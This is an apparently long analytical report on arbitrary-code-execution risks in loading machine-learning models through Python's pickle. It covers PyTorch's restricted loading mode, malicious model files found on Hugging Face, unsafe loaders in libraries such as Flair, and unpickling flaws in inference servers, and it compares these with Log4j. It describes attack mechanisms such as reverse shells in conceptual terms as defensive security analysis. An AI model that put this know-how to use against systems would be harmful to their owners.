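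A format that uses only JSON can still allow code to run. Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, saves a JSON tree whose entries can name Python types and functions. The user has to approve any name that isn't already trusted. A file's extension also doesn't reliably show whether loading the file can run code. The joblib, dill and cloudpickle formats all extend pickle, and a NumPy array file that appears to hold only numbers can contain pickled objects.

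### Warnings since 2001

Python's developers have known since at least 2001 that pickle is unsafe with untrusted files. In November of that year one of them, Jeremy Hylton, wrote in the Python-bugs-list thread *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001) that, as far as he could tell, pickle's original design requirements had not included loading files securely from untrusted sources. The Python 2.2 manual advised against unpickling anything of dubious origin, such as text arriving over a network, in its section *3.14.6 Security*.

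Python 2.2 also had a safety check. Pickle would refuse to call a function or constructor unless its author had marked it as safe or somebody had added it to a registry. This allowlist was consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, but Python's developers removed it in version 2.3. In the proposal explaining the change, they wrote that the check gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had audited the code to prove that an untrusted pickle couldn't invoke something unwanted, and bugs made the check easy to bypass. On the developers' mailing list, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, called unpickling files from an untrusted source "insane" (van Rossum, 2003, *new features for 2.3?*).

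The developers gave another reason in a source code comment they added in January 2003, which appears in Python-checkins' *python/dist/src/Lib pickletools.py,1.19,1.20*. They wrote that no use case justified the expense of a proper security analysis. That was probably a fair judgement when few people exchanged pickle files with strangers, but model hubs have since created such a use case. Van Rossum kept the feature that lets a program decide which names a file may import, and restricted loaders such as PyTorch's apply the same idea.

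Security researchers have publicised attacks on pickle since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. Python's documentation now prominently warns that the pickle module "is not secure" and advises readers to unpickle only data they trust. PyTorch's developers chose pickle for `torch.save` long after the danger was publicly known.

### What researchers have found on model hubs

Three research teams have searched Hugging Face for harmful files. Casey and colleagues loaded models in an isolated environment and recorded the system operations each model performed. Zhao and colleagues extracted suspicious code from files without running it, using a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran each model and recorded its behaviour.

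| Study | Models examined | Malicious | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The rates aren't comparable because the teams chose their models differently and used different definitions and tools. Zhao and colleagues' total, for example, includes 133,058 empty repositories. Ali and Case also examined 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle, and found nothing malicious.

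Most of the malicious files relied on pickle. Of Zhao and colleagues' 91 files, 76 used pickle or one of its variants and the other 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Ali and Case's first 41 were all in pickle, a format built on pickle, or NumPy files, which can contain pickled data.

The most common serious harm was a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that gives an attacker a command line on it. Nine of Casey and colleagues' 14 files opened one. The other five look like experiments. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a taunt. Zhao and colleagues found that one account had uploaded ten models whose reverse shells connected to servers in places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The uploader had labelled the models as for research and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked. The code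 the two teams published is almost identical, so they may have counted some of the same files.

Zhao and colleagues also report a program that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. It came in a dataset-loading script, not a model file. The script was one of nine malicious ones among 176,386 datasets.

Ali and Case classify two of their first 41 files as real malware. One was a 10.2-kilobyte file disguised as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. It opened a reverse shell, and people or automated systems had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before the researchers caught it. The other was disguised as an add-on for a fine-tuned model. It sent outside servers details about the computer, the list of user accounts, and the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

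Most of the remaining 39 have "poc" (proof of concept), "bypass" or "test" in their names, and one account uploaded nine of them. The 105 found later again included two pieces of real malware, one of which searched the user's command history for credentials. In total, there were four real attacks in 329,164 Hugging Face models, or about one in 82,000. The true number is likely higher, because Ali and Case's method can only catch files that misbehave while being monitored. When they ran other tools on 10,000 of the models and checked the results by hand, they found eight malicious files, including three their own system had missed.

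Kellas and colleagues cite the Ant Group study for a fivefold year-over-year rise in the rate of malicious model uploads. Zhao and colleagues, who ran that study, more cautiously describe a "fluctuating but generally increasing trend" between March 2022 and June 2024, with the highest shares in the last two quarters. The trend is based on only 91 models and nine dataset scripts over 28 months, and some of the models were researchers' demonstrations. A single busy account can change it, since one account uploaded ten models, about a tenth of the total. The fivefold figure is reasonable evidence that interest in the technique grew, but weak evidence of how fast real attacks increased.

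Pickle files are still common among newly published models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these repositories, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

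## How does unsafe loading reach programs that never asked for it?

A programmer who never uses pickle in her own code can still run a stranger's pickle file. One of her packages may open the file with PyTorch's restricted mode off, or her program may download a model in a format she never checked. The server that runs her model may also unpickle messages it receives over a network, so the danger isn't limited to model files.

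### Packages that turn the restricted mode off

Kellas and colleagues traced how unsafe loading reaches programs through a package, using the language-processing library Flair as their example. They examined ner-english-fast, a Flair model that finds names in English text and has had over a million downloads. Its documentation directs users to `SequenceTagger.load`, which opens the file with PyTorch's restricted mode off. Flair's developers turned that mode off because their model files use functions and classes that are not on PyTorch's allowlist, so the restricted mode cannot open them.

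Hugging Face's scanner warns users that some of this model's imports are suspicious. The model is harmless, but to confirm this, Kellas and colleagues had to go through its operations by hand and read Flair's source code to check that they belonged there. Few people who want a model to find names in a document will do that.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found the same setting elsewhere in the library. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) concerns Flair's embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers with the help of a small language model. The file reaches pickle in four steps:

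1. A user creates a `FlairEmbeddings` object and gives it the name of a model file.
2. Flair passes the name to its own function, `load_language_model`.
3. That function calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`.
4. PyTorch hands the file to Python's ordinary pickle loader.

Flair then reads eleven items from the loaded file. The restricted mode accepts ten of them: the state dict and nine numbers, yes-or-no flags or short pieces of text. The eleventh is the model's vocabulary, an object of one of Flair's own classes. Flair therefore seems to need pickle's full powers here only for the vocabulary, which its developers could probably have saved as a plain list.

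HiddenLayer scored the flaw 8.4 out of 10. An attacker still has to get a victim to load a particular file, so the flaw is less exposed than one that anyone on the internet can reach. HiddenLayer emailed the Flair project in December 2025 and again in February 2026, received no reply, and published its report on 26 February. The flaw then affected every version from 0.4.1 to the latest.

Upgrading PyTorch does not help Flair's users, because version 2.6 changed only the default and Flair's call sets the option itself.

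The wording of PyTorch's error message may encourage maintainers to turn off its restricted loading mode. When that mode refuses a file, the first option listed is to run `torch.load` again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed". This option comes with a warning that it can run arbitrary code and is only for files from a trusted source. The second option is to add the refused function to the allowlist. A copy of the message appears in a pull request on GitHub.

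That advice suits someone loading one file from a source she knows, but a maintainer who writes the same setting into a library vouches for every file its users open with it. Kellas and colleagues attribute this choice to convenience and pressure from end users. Saltzer and Schroeder expected complaints to get an allowlist corrected, but Flair's maintainers turned off the whole list instead.

gimdonghui's *Fix* (2025) is a patch to Coqui TTS, an open-source text-to-speech library. Dated 21 March 2025, it overrides the new default by adding `weights_only=False` to two lines "for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility". Both lines are in a helper function that other parts of the library use to open files. The helper passes on any options its caller supplies, and Python raises an error when the same option arrives twice, so a caller who asked for the restricted mode would get a crash. The patch is evidence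 of what one user needed, but it doesn't establish that the project ever released the change.

In Coqui's *Load weights only in torch.load*, which the maintainers merged, a contributor turned on the restricted mode at more than twenty call sites and added eleven functions and classes to the allowlist, most of them for two families of speech models, Bark and XTTS. The change also raised the library's minimum PyTorch version from 2.1 to 2.4.

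Even Coqui's careful approach affects other packages. Its code adds eleven entries when a program imports the library, and PyTorch keeps one allowlist for the whole running program, so every other package that uses the restricted mode will accept those entries too. The entries look harmless, but a program that imports ten libraries like this has an allowlist that no single person has reviewed. PyTorch also offers a temporary form, which adds entries only during a particular load.

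### Model files that no package list mentions

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) treats a ready-made model as a new type of software dependency, different from an ordinary library. Coqui's merged change edits a separate list for each type. One list names Python packages and their version requirements, such as PyTorch 2.4 or later. The other gives web addresses for model files, including several that Bark needs. The library downloads any Bark file it can't find on the user's computer.

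`pip freeze` prints the packages in the first list and nothing from the second. A security team that compares its installed packages with published advisories will check PyTorch but not Bark's files, although pickle files can run code just as packages can. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face and cites earlier research that found dependencies on models to be "often implicit and poorly tracked".

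A file downloaded at run time can also change without anyone publishing a new release. If a program fetches whatever file is currently at an address, whoever controls that address can replace the file, and the next new installation gets the replacement. Open version requirements in npm have a similar effect, but a downloaded file may have no version number to compare. Programs can avoid this by requesting one fixed revision of a model and checking that the file matches it.

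Models also depend on other models. A developer may fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on her own examples. If the original file contained malicious instructions, the state dict she saves at the end normally won't, because `torch.save` writes a fresh description of the tensors. But the instructions ran on her machine when she opened the original, so the attacker could tamper with whatever she publishes next.

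Some developers publish only a small add-on that adjusts an existing model. Anyone who uses the add-on has to load both files, often from two publishers. One of Ali and Case's malicious files was disguised as such an add-on.

Malicious model files can come from inside a company as well as from a public hub. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice of the new default, mentions an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who attacked a large training cluster by putting code into model checkpoints. Training jobs routinely reload their own checkpoints, so a team that loads no outside files may still open one that a colleague has altered.

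### Servers that unpickle messages

Companies that offer large language models run them on inference servers, programs that load a model and answer requests. A big model needs several processes, often on several machines, and these constantly exchange messages. Many servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a convenience function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it. The sender can therefore run code on the receiving machine, just as the maker of a pickle file can run code on a machine that loads it. Without authentication, anyone who can connect can do this.

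Oligo Security reported in *ShadowMQ* in November 2025 that this flaw had spread through copying. Oligo, which sells software that monitors running programs, first found it in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. It then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, and two popular open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

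The developers repaired the flaw in different ways, according to Oligo:

| Server | Date | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw as the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | A check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Max Server | June 2025 | MessagePack, a compact relative of JSON, in place of pickle |

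Meta and Modular removed the mechanism, which applies economy of mechanism directly. NVIDIA's fix restricts who can send a message, so it depends on the key staying secret. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had no fix when Oligo published its report. Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete.

When a package depends on vLLM, the installer records the dependency, and a tool can warn that the installed version has a known flaw. SGLang's developers copied a file instead, which leaves no such record, so a company that ran SGLang and checked its packages against the vLLM advisory would have found nothing wrong. Someone has to find the flaw, publish an advisory and fix the code separately for each project that contains a copy.

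Oligo's account probably overstates the danger somewhat. According to the vLLM advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the flaw affected only an older engine, off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when an operator split a model across several machines in a particular way. The vLLM developers did not expect many people to do that. Severity estimates also differed for Llama Stack, for which The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3.

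Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The researchers identified the connections by the greeting ZeroMQ sends at the start. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the greeting doesn't show whether a program unpickles messages, so the number of vulnerable servers could be much smaller.

SGLang's developers were still dealing with the problem in 2026. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described two more cases of unsafe unpickling in the server, which version 0.5.10 fixed. One let an attacker run code through a ZeroMQ connection without logging in. In July another case turned up in a backup feature, recorded in *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. It can be exploited only if an operator turns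 the feature on and the server is reachable over the network.

In another notice, about an SGLang flaw that had no patch at the time, CERT/CC wrote that the maintainers had begun moving the code to MessagePack. Until that move was finished, operators could protect themselves by setting an option for pickle messages to "false". They would have to know that the option existed, just as Log4j's users had to know about theirs in 2021.

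Similar flaws have appeared in servers that Oligo did not name. ktransformers unpickled messages from a ZeroMQ connection that listened on all of a machine's network interfaces (OSV, *CVE-2026-63767*, 2026). LightLLM unpickled data from a WebSocket, an ordinary web connection (OffSeq, *CVE-2026-90919*, 2026), so replacing ZeroMQ would not fix the problem.

According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy's server checked whether a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it. By then, any instructions in the message had already run. For pickle, complete mediation requires a check before the first instruction runs.

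It isn't clear how many of these later cases involve copying. Oligo says developers might also make the same mistake independently, because the documentation rarely warns about functions such as `recv_pyobj` and AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

### LMCache's safe default and unsafe example

LMCache is open-source software that stores and reuses intermediate results so that servers such as vLLM answer faster. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in LMCache, CVE-2026-105192, with a severity score of 9.8 (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, 2026). The first affected version, 0.3.9, came out in October 2025, a year after Meta fixed the same kind of flaw in Llama Stack.

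The flaw is in a mode where LMCache runs as a separate server shared by several model processes, which send it messages through ZeroMQ without logging in. One type of message contains pickled data, which the server unpickled while still reading the message, before checking its type. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory with added analysis, notes that the messages were in MessagePack. The developers had used MessagePack's extension feature to put pickled data inside them. A program that uses a safe format can therefore still be unsafe, because the format may allow unsafe data inside it.

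LMCache's server had a safe network default, accepting connections only from programs on the same machine. But the project also published an example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, that made the server listen on every network interface. Operators who share a cache between machines need some setting like this, and many people start from a project's example, so for them the example is effectively the default. The official container images, which package LMCache ready to run, also ran it as root, the user with full powers inside the container.

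No fixed version existed on the day of disclosure. JFrog advised operators to keep the server off routable addresses and warned that a firewall would reduce the risk without removing it, because any machine that could still connect could run code. LMCache's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6, and the advisory for the fix was published on 16 October. They replaced pickle with a list of permitted MessagePack types, changed the example configurations to listen only locally, and stopped running the containers as root. Not running as root would not stop an attack, but it would limit what an attacker could do afterwards.

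### How much pickle is in circulation

Kellas and colleagues have the best count of pickle files on Hugging Face. In March 2025 they looked at the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month (a repository is the folder in which a publisher keeps a model's files). Of these, 44.9% held at least one pickle file and 21% held models only in that format. Elsewhere in the paper they count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the total, so the 21% may be a little low.

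People and automated systems downloaded from the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but that figure is a weaker guide to exposure because their users may load only the safetensors file.

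Qin and colleagues' later figure of 9.3% is far lower, but the two figures don't show a trend. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, however old, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created from July 2025 onwards. Publishers rarely convert old models, and when they do, they often leave the pickle file in place for older software.

As a rough calculation, if all 16,661 repositories from March 2025 were still popular alongside the 10,023 new ones, about 7,480 of the old and 929 of the new would contain pickle, or 32% of the total. The real figure will differ, since some old models lose their users and neither count includes repositories created between March and July 2025. But pickle use can fall sharply among new models while falling much less among the models people download.

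The teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues started with extensions, which gave them 10,125 suspected files, then checked those files using Hugging Face's scan results or their own tests. They ruled out 580, about 6%, because loading them did not require pickle. An extension-only count is therefore likely to be a little high, but not by enough to explain a gap between 45% and 9%, so new publishers very probably use pickle less than earlier ones did.

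### The missing count of programs

These counts cover models, but a person's risk also depends on how their programs open those models. No published study appears to count the packages on PyPI, Python's main public package repository, that depend directly or indirectly on a library that loads pickle files without restrictions.

Researchers have come close to answering this question. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of packages built on TensorFlow and PyTorch, which found short dependency chains and a rapidly growing number of dependents. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) cites related work in which many projects relied on a few critical packages, and studies known vulnerabilities in the Python packages that language-model projects use. Such a study can miss unsafe loaders that have no CVE number,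 as Flair's did not until February 2026.

Google's survey of Maven could count affected packages from their version requirements because the faulty code was in particular versions of Log4j. For PyTorch, the fault is in how a package calls the loader. Suppose 100 packages depend on PyTorch. Sixty never load a file, 25 call `torch.load` without specifying whether to use restricted mode, ten turn that mode on, and five turn it off. A count based on version requirements would include all 100. But only five load files without restriction under PyTorch 2.6 or later, and 30 do under older versions, where restricted mode is off by default.

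To get an accurate count, researchers would have to read the code at every call site and find out which PyTorch version each user has. They would also need to know where the files come from, since a package that loads only files it has just written is at much less risk than one that fetches them from a hub. Even then, the count would not include SGLang's copy of vLLM's code or the model files that programs download for themselves.

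## How far does the comparison with Log4j hold?

Log4j and pickle-based loaders are most alike in design, because the developers of both left a powerful feature on by default. They differ more in how an attacker reaches a victim and in what a repair involves.

| Point | Log4j | Model loading | Does the comparison hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How deeply the component sits | Often several levels down | Apparently fewer levels down, but the unsafe setting is hard to see | Partly |
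| An intended feature, on by default | Yes, until 2.15.0 | Yes for pickle, and for PyTorch until 2.6 | Yes |
| Who can supply the dangerous input | Anyone whose text the program logs | Whoever made a file that somebody loads; for some servers, anyone who can connect | No for files, yes for exposed servers |
| Whether developers had warning | Hardly any | Yes, since 2001 | No for direct callers, largely yes for indirect users |
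| Where a fix can go | One library | The framework, each call site and the stored files | Partly |
| What the fix breaks | Very little | Some old model files stop loading | No |

### Depth and defaults

Because Log4j sat deep in dependency chains, companies didn't know they were running it, and fixes had to pass through every package in between. A person who loads a model knows she is loading one, usually with a library she picked herself, but she can't easily see how that library opens the file. In Flair, the unsafe setting is only one level below the user's program, and dependency chains built on PyTorch appear to be short, but without a full count it is unclear how common deeper cases are.

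The defaults are a much closer match. *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis* (Prechelt and Fischer, 2026) uses Log4j's code history, bug reports and mailing lists to reconstruct how its placeholder feature came to be on by default. In November 2014 Moritz Löser, an outsider to the project, complained that Log4j was altering text he wanted to log because the text looked like a date placeholder. He asked for a switch to disable placeholders and thought they should probably be off by default. The team took 16 months to start discussing this. In August 2016 they added an option that administrators could put in a log format to turn placeholders off in messages, but left them on by default. Löser was worried about garbled logs, not attackers, but the default he suggested would have prevented Log4Shell.

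PyTorch went through a similar stage, in which its developers offered the restricted mode as an option but kept unrestricted loading as the default. When PyTorch later announced the change of default, it called unrestricted loading "inherently unsafe."

Prechelt and Fischer blame the Log4j team's habit of preferring more functionality to less. The creator of Log4j 1 told an interviewer that he used to reject 95% of change requests. Ralph Goers, who led Log4j 2, accepted changes more readily and told the researchers that his main aim had been a large and active community, which he expected to produce many new features. The researchers inferred the habit from a handful of episodes, so their explanation is less certain than their chronology, although Goers and another leading developer agreed with it. Whether or not the explanation is right, the team had moved far from economy of mechanism.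 Pickle handled a broad range of objects from the start because its purpose was to save almost any object.

### Who can supply the dangerous input

An attacker using the Log4j flaw could send the same text to every address on the internet without knowing who was there. An attacker with a malicious model file has to publish it and wait for someone to open it, or persuade a particular person to do so. Ali and Case's fake language model had about a hundred downloads in three days, whereas attempts to exploit Log4j came in at hundreds per second, even if researchers sent many of them and most of them probably failed.

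The difference shrinks when a server loads files automatically. Suppose a company's website measures the accuracy of any model a customer uploads. If its server opens the uploads with an unrestricted loader, any customer can run code on it, much as any visitor could on a server with the old Log4j.

Servers that unpickle network messages are even closer to the Log4j case, and some of PyTorch's own features work this way. PyTorch can split a job across several machines, and its *Security Policy* warns that these distributed features accept connections from anywhere and carry out the work they receive without any checks. Anyone on the same network can therefore run code with the same permissions as the person running PyTorch. The developers intend the features for internal networks only.

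That restriction is practical for a training cluster, which doesn't need to accept connections from strangers. It would not have worked for Log4j, because attackers sent the dangerous text through the same web forms and requests that customers used. An operator who follows PyTorch's advice is therefore much less exposed than a Log4j user was, but one who leaves the connection open to the internet is about as exposed.

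### What developers had been told

Log4j's documentation described placeholders as a way to add values to the configuration. Prechelt and Fischer found only one sentence in it, in an obscure paragraph, about placeholders in logged messages. The Java documentation gave hardly any hint that a JNDI request could load and run code from another machine. Java later gained a setting that limits what such requests can return, but it was permissive by default in versions 8, 11 and 17. Prechelt and Fischer found the safe default only in version 20, released after Log4Shell.

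The Log4j team was building on a dangerous component without knowing it. Goers told the researchers that "nobody in their right minds" would expect a JNDI request to download and run code. In January 2018, when a colleague listed the parts of Java that Log4j relied on, Goers asked, "Where are we using JNDI?", although he had accepted the feature himself in 2013. Two security researchers, Muñoz and Mirosh, had already presented attacks through JNDI at the Black Hat conference in 2016, but nobody connected their talk with Log4j.

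PyTorch's developers also built on a dangerous component, but pickle's documentation had carried a warning for years before they chose it. PyTorch's current reference page, *torch.load*, repeats the warning never to load data from an untrusted source, even though the restricted mode is now the default. The security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that nobody must load an untrusted file with the restricted mode off. A programmer who calls `torch.load` directly has had far better warning than any Log4j user did.

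### Documented behaviour or a vulnerability?

Because the warnings exist, many developers say that unsafe pickle loading isn't a vulnerability. They argue that a function that rebuilds arbitrary objects has to run code, just as Python has to run any script a user gives it. Only the caller knows where a file came from, and there is nothing wrong with a program reloading a file it just wrote. They therefore hold the person who loads an untrusted file responsible for it.

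This objection has affected official vulnerability records. In May 2020 scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, received a CVE number because `joblib.load`, a pickle-based function, could run commands from an untrusted file. MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092* is labelled "disputed", with a note that the function is documented as unsafe and that users are responsible for using it securely. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) gives the same flaw a critical score of 9.8.

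Reports about PyTorch's distributed features have been treated similarly. MITRE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024), about a distributed feature that unpickles messages, is also marked as disputed, because several parties called this "intended behavior". According to GitLab's *PyTorch* listing, another advisory, about a related part of PyTorch, was withdrawn because it described "known functionality of PyTorch". PyTorch's security policy rules out such reports in advance, because it doesn't count any of the dangers it warns users about, including untrusted models, as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

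An indirect user, such as someone who types `Classifier.load('ner')`, never sees the warning or sets the option. PyTorch's reference page would not help them, because it says that the restricted mode is on by default, and Flair turns it off. Even a direct user may not understand the risk. In April 2025 a researcher reported a way to run code despite the restricted mode, and he wrote in the resulting advisory, OSV's *PyTorch*, that "everyone knows that weights_only=False is unsafe".

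A survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests otherwise. They showed 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models short loading scripts and asked how comfortable they would be running them. Only 28 mentioned the risk of running arbitrary code when PyTorch's restricted mode was off, while 44 did for a Keras script with `safe_mode=False`. Part of the gap may be due to the names, since "safe mode" is clearly about safety and PyTorch's "weights only" isn't. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. They didn't tell participants that the survey was about security, which probably made the answers more natural.

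Both sides can find support in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern when an organisation should issue a CVE number. Under the version in force since August, an organisation should generally treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if they are surprising or poorly documented. That describes Log4j well. But the organisation may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability, and it should not treat an authorised user's well-documented, non-default choice as one. It should also consider how people commonly use the product.

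The objection that the danger is documented is weakest when the dangerous use is common. If Log4j's manual had prominently warned that logged text could run code, few people would have accepted this as an answer to Log4Shell, because programs log strangers' text all day and operators couldn't have obeyed the warning without giving up logging. Loading a stranger's model has become ordinary too, since model hubs exist for that purpose. "Never load data from an untrusted source" is still sound advice, but many users can't follow it because they have no way to judge the source.

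The objection is right about pickle and `joblib.load` as functions, and about a programmer who calls them directly on a file she chose. It is wrong if it puts the duty on every end user. The reply shows that a fault exists, but the fault lies with the developers of the library between pickle and the user, rather than with pickle. Those developers read the warning, chose the unsafe option and let users pass in files from anywhere.

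The CVE rules lead to much the same result through different reasoning. If a function can be used securely and a program uses it insecurely, that program gets its own CVE number. The function itself gets a single number only if there is no secure way to use it. `torch.load` has a secure option, so each program that calls it insecurely gets its own number. NVD's *CVE-2026-31214*, for example, concerns one script for shrinking checkpoints that called `torch.load` without turning on the restricted mode. For `joblib.load`, the answer depends on whether "load only your own files" counts as secure use, which may be why its CVE entry is still in dispute.

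Blaming the caller is fair, but it makes it harder to warn users. One CVE number covered Log4j for every package that used it, whereas each careless caller needs its own, and users of a package that nobody has examined get no warning.

Even people responsible for the same software can disagree about what counts as a security flaw. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras silently ignored its safe mode when opening files in its older format. Google's security team declined to treat the behavior as a flaw, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras maintainers fixed it anyway, and the flaw received a CVE number.

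### Where a fix can go and what it breaks

Apache could fix Log4j in one library. Programs that got the new version were safe even if the packages in between didn't change how they logged. A new default in PyTorch has part of this effect, because it applies to every caller that left the option unset. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 packages, upgrading PyTorch immediately protects 25, but not the five that turn the restricted mode off. Those five may also be the riskiest, since a developer has little reason to turn it off unless her files won't load in that mode.

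As with Log4j, programs that stay on an old version of a model-loading library get no protection from later fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9.0 was released with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still got far more downloads than most newer ones. They don't claim this is rigorous proof, but the pattern resembles the continuing downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions. The new default in `torch.load` also doesn't protect servers that unpickle messages, because they call pickle directly.

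Log4j's fix broke very little, although testing and installing the new versions took a great deal of work. Most users had never known that placeholders worked in log messages, so few could have depended on them, and old logs were still readable as ordinary text.

Model files, by contrast, rely on the feature that the fix restricts. Under PyTorch's new default, files that hold whole models fail to load, and files containing NumPy arrays or certain specialised tensors need additions to the allowlist. Python's developers could not remove function calls from pickle without making a vast number of saved objects unreadable.

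Upgrading a library also leaves old files unchanged on people's disks and on hubs. A publisher can convert a model to a safer format, but some publishers no longer maintain their models, so someone else has to open the old file to convert it. If the file won't open in restricted mode, that person takes the risk that conversion is meant to remove.

People therefore tend to go back to the unsafe setting when the safe one breaks something, as Flair's developers did, whereas hardly anybody had a reason to want Log4j's message placeholders back.

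### The records of harm

Attackers did real damage through Log4j, though less than experts had feared. Besides the ransomware cases, the Cyber Safety Review Board collected reports that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners, and that the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and state-backed groups had used the flaw. A wave of attacks on servers running VMware Horizon, a remote-desktop product, began on 19 January 2022.

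Attempts to exploit Log4j have continued for years. For *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) monitored 209 internet addresses in India that host no services, so almost anything arriving there is a scan or an attack. Their system answered each connection to record what the sender would do next. They still saw Log4j attempts in October 2025, though from a smaller group of machines that kept returning. None of these attempts could succeed, so the study measures attackers' interest, not damage.

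There is much less evidence of attacks through model files than through Log4j. The clearest case of damage is the ByteDance intern's attack on a training cluster, but he was an insider and did not need a public hub. Researchers found two malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2025, which The Hacker News reported were probably a proof of concept, not an active attack. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), CISA recorded no exploitation of a flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode when it assessed the flaw on 30 January 2026, but the flaw was newly disclosed, so that entry can't rule out later attacks.

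Scanner counts look more alarming. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, which Digregorio and colleagues cite as evidence that the threat is real. But when they uploaded a Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing, Protect AI's scanner called it suspicious. In Qin and colleagues' more recent sample, Hugging Face labelled 21 of 8,859 pickle-based files unsafe, or about one in 420, far above Ali and Case's rate of roughly one real attack in 82,000 models.

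Some of the gap in known harm between Log4j and model files must come from how easily people can observe each attack. Attempts to exploit Log4j cross the public internet, where anyone with spare IP addresses can record them. A malicious model runs on a private machine, so people count the attack only if the owner notices and reports it. The known harm from Log4j is still far larger, and it would take a great many unreported model attacks to close the gap.

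## What did safer defaults in the loaders achieve?

PyTorch's developers could not remove function calls from pickle without making old files unreadable, so they added a restricted loader and kept the ordinary one. The restricted loader became an option in 2022 and the default in 2025.

### From an option to a default

Kellas and colleagues trace the `weights_only` option to PyTorch 1.13, in late 2022. For the next two years, a call to `torch.load` that left the option out still used Python's ordinary pickle loader. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that this would change, and changed it in version 2.6. (Kellas and colleagues date that release to November 2024, but PyTorch (2025) announced it on 29 January 2025.)

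The release announcement calls the new default an "important security improvement measure" and warns that it breaks compatibility. In the forum notice they posted when the change reached PyTorch's test builds, the developers made the more modest claim that they expected it to "incrementally improve the safety of torch.load". The later record fits the more modest claim better.

### How the restricted loader works

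Python's ordinary pickle loader imports whatever function or class a file names. PyTorch's developers wrote a restricted version that never imports anything. It looks up each name on a list of approved functions and classes, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. The default list covers what a state dict of ordinary tensors needs, along with basic types such as numbers and text.

The `Vocabulary` object from the earlier example fails this check. If its developer saves it with `torch.save` and loads it again, the ordinary loader imports `labels.py`, which runs the code in that file, and then calls the class. The restricted loader looks for `labels.Vocabulary` at the import instruction, doesn't find it, and stops before either step.

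The developer can approve the class herself:

```python
import torch
from labels import Vocabulary

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([Vocabulary]):
    saved = torch.load("words.pt")
```

The approval applies only to loads inside the `with` block. Her own program imports `Vocabulary`, so the file still doesn't determine which code Python imports.

Approving a class lets a file create objects of that class and set their contents, and approving a function lets a file call it. This is harmless for `Vocabulary`, since the worst a stranger could easily do is supply odd words. Creating an object of another class might open files or start programs. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* tells users, in an example, to make sure a class is safe "when loaded from an arbitrary checkpoint". To follow that advice, a user has to read the class's code with an attacker in mind, and nobody reviewed Log4j's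 lookups that way in 2013.

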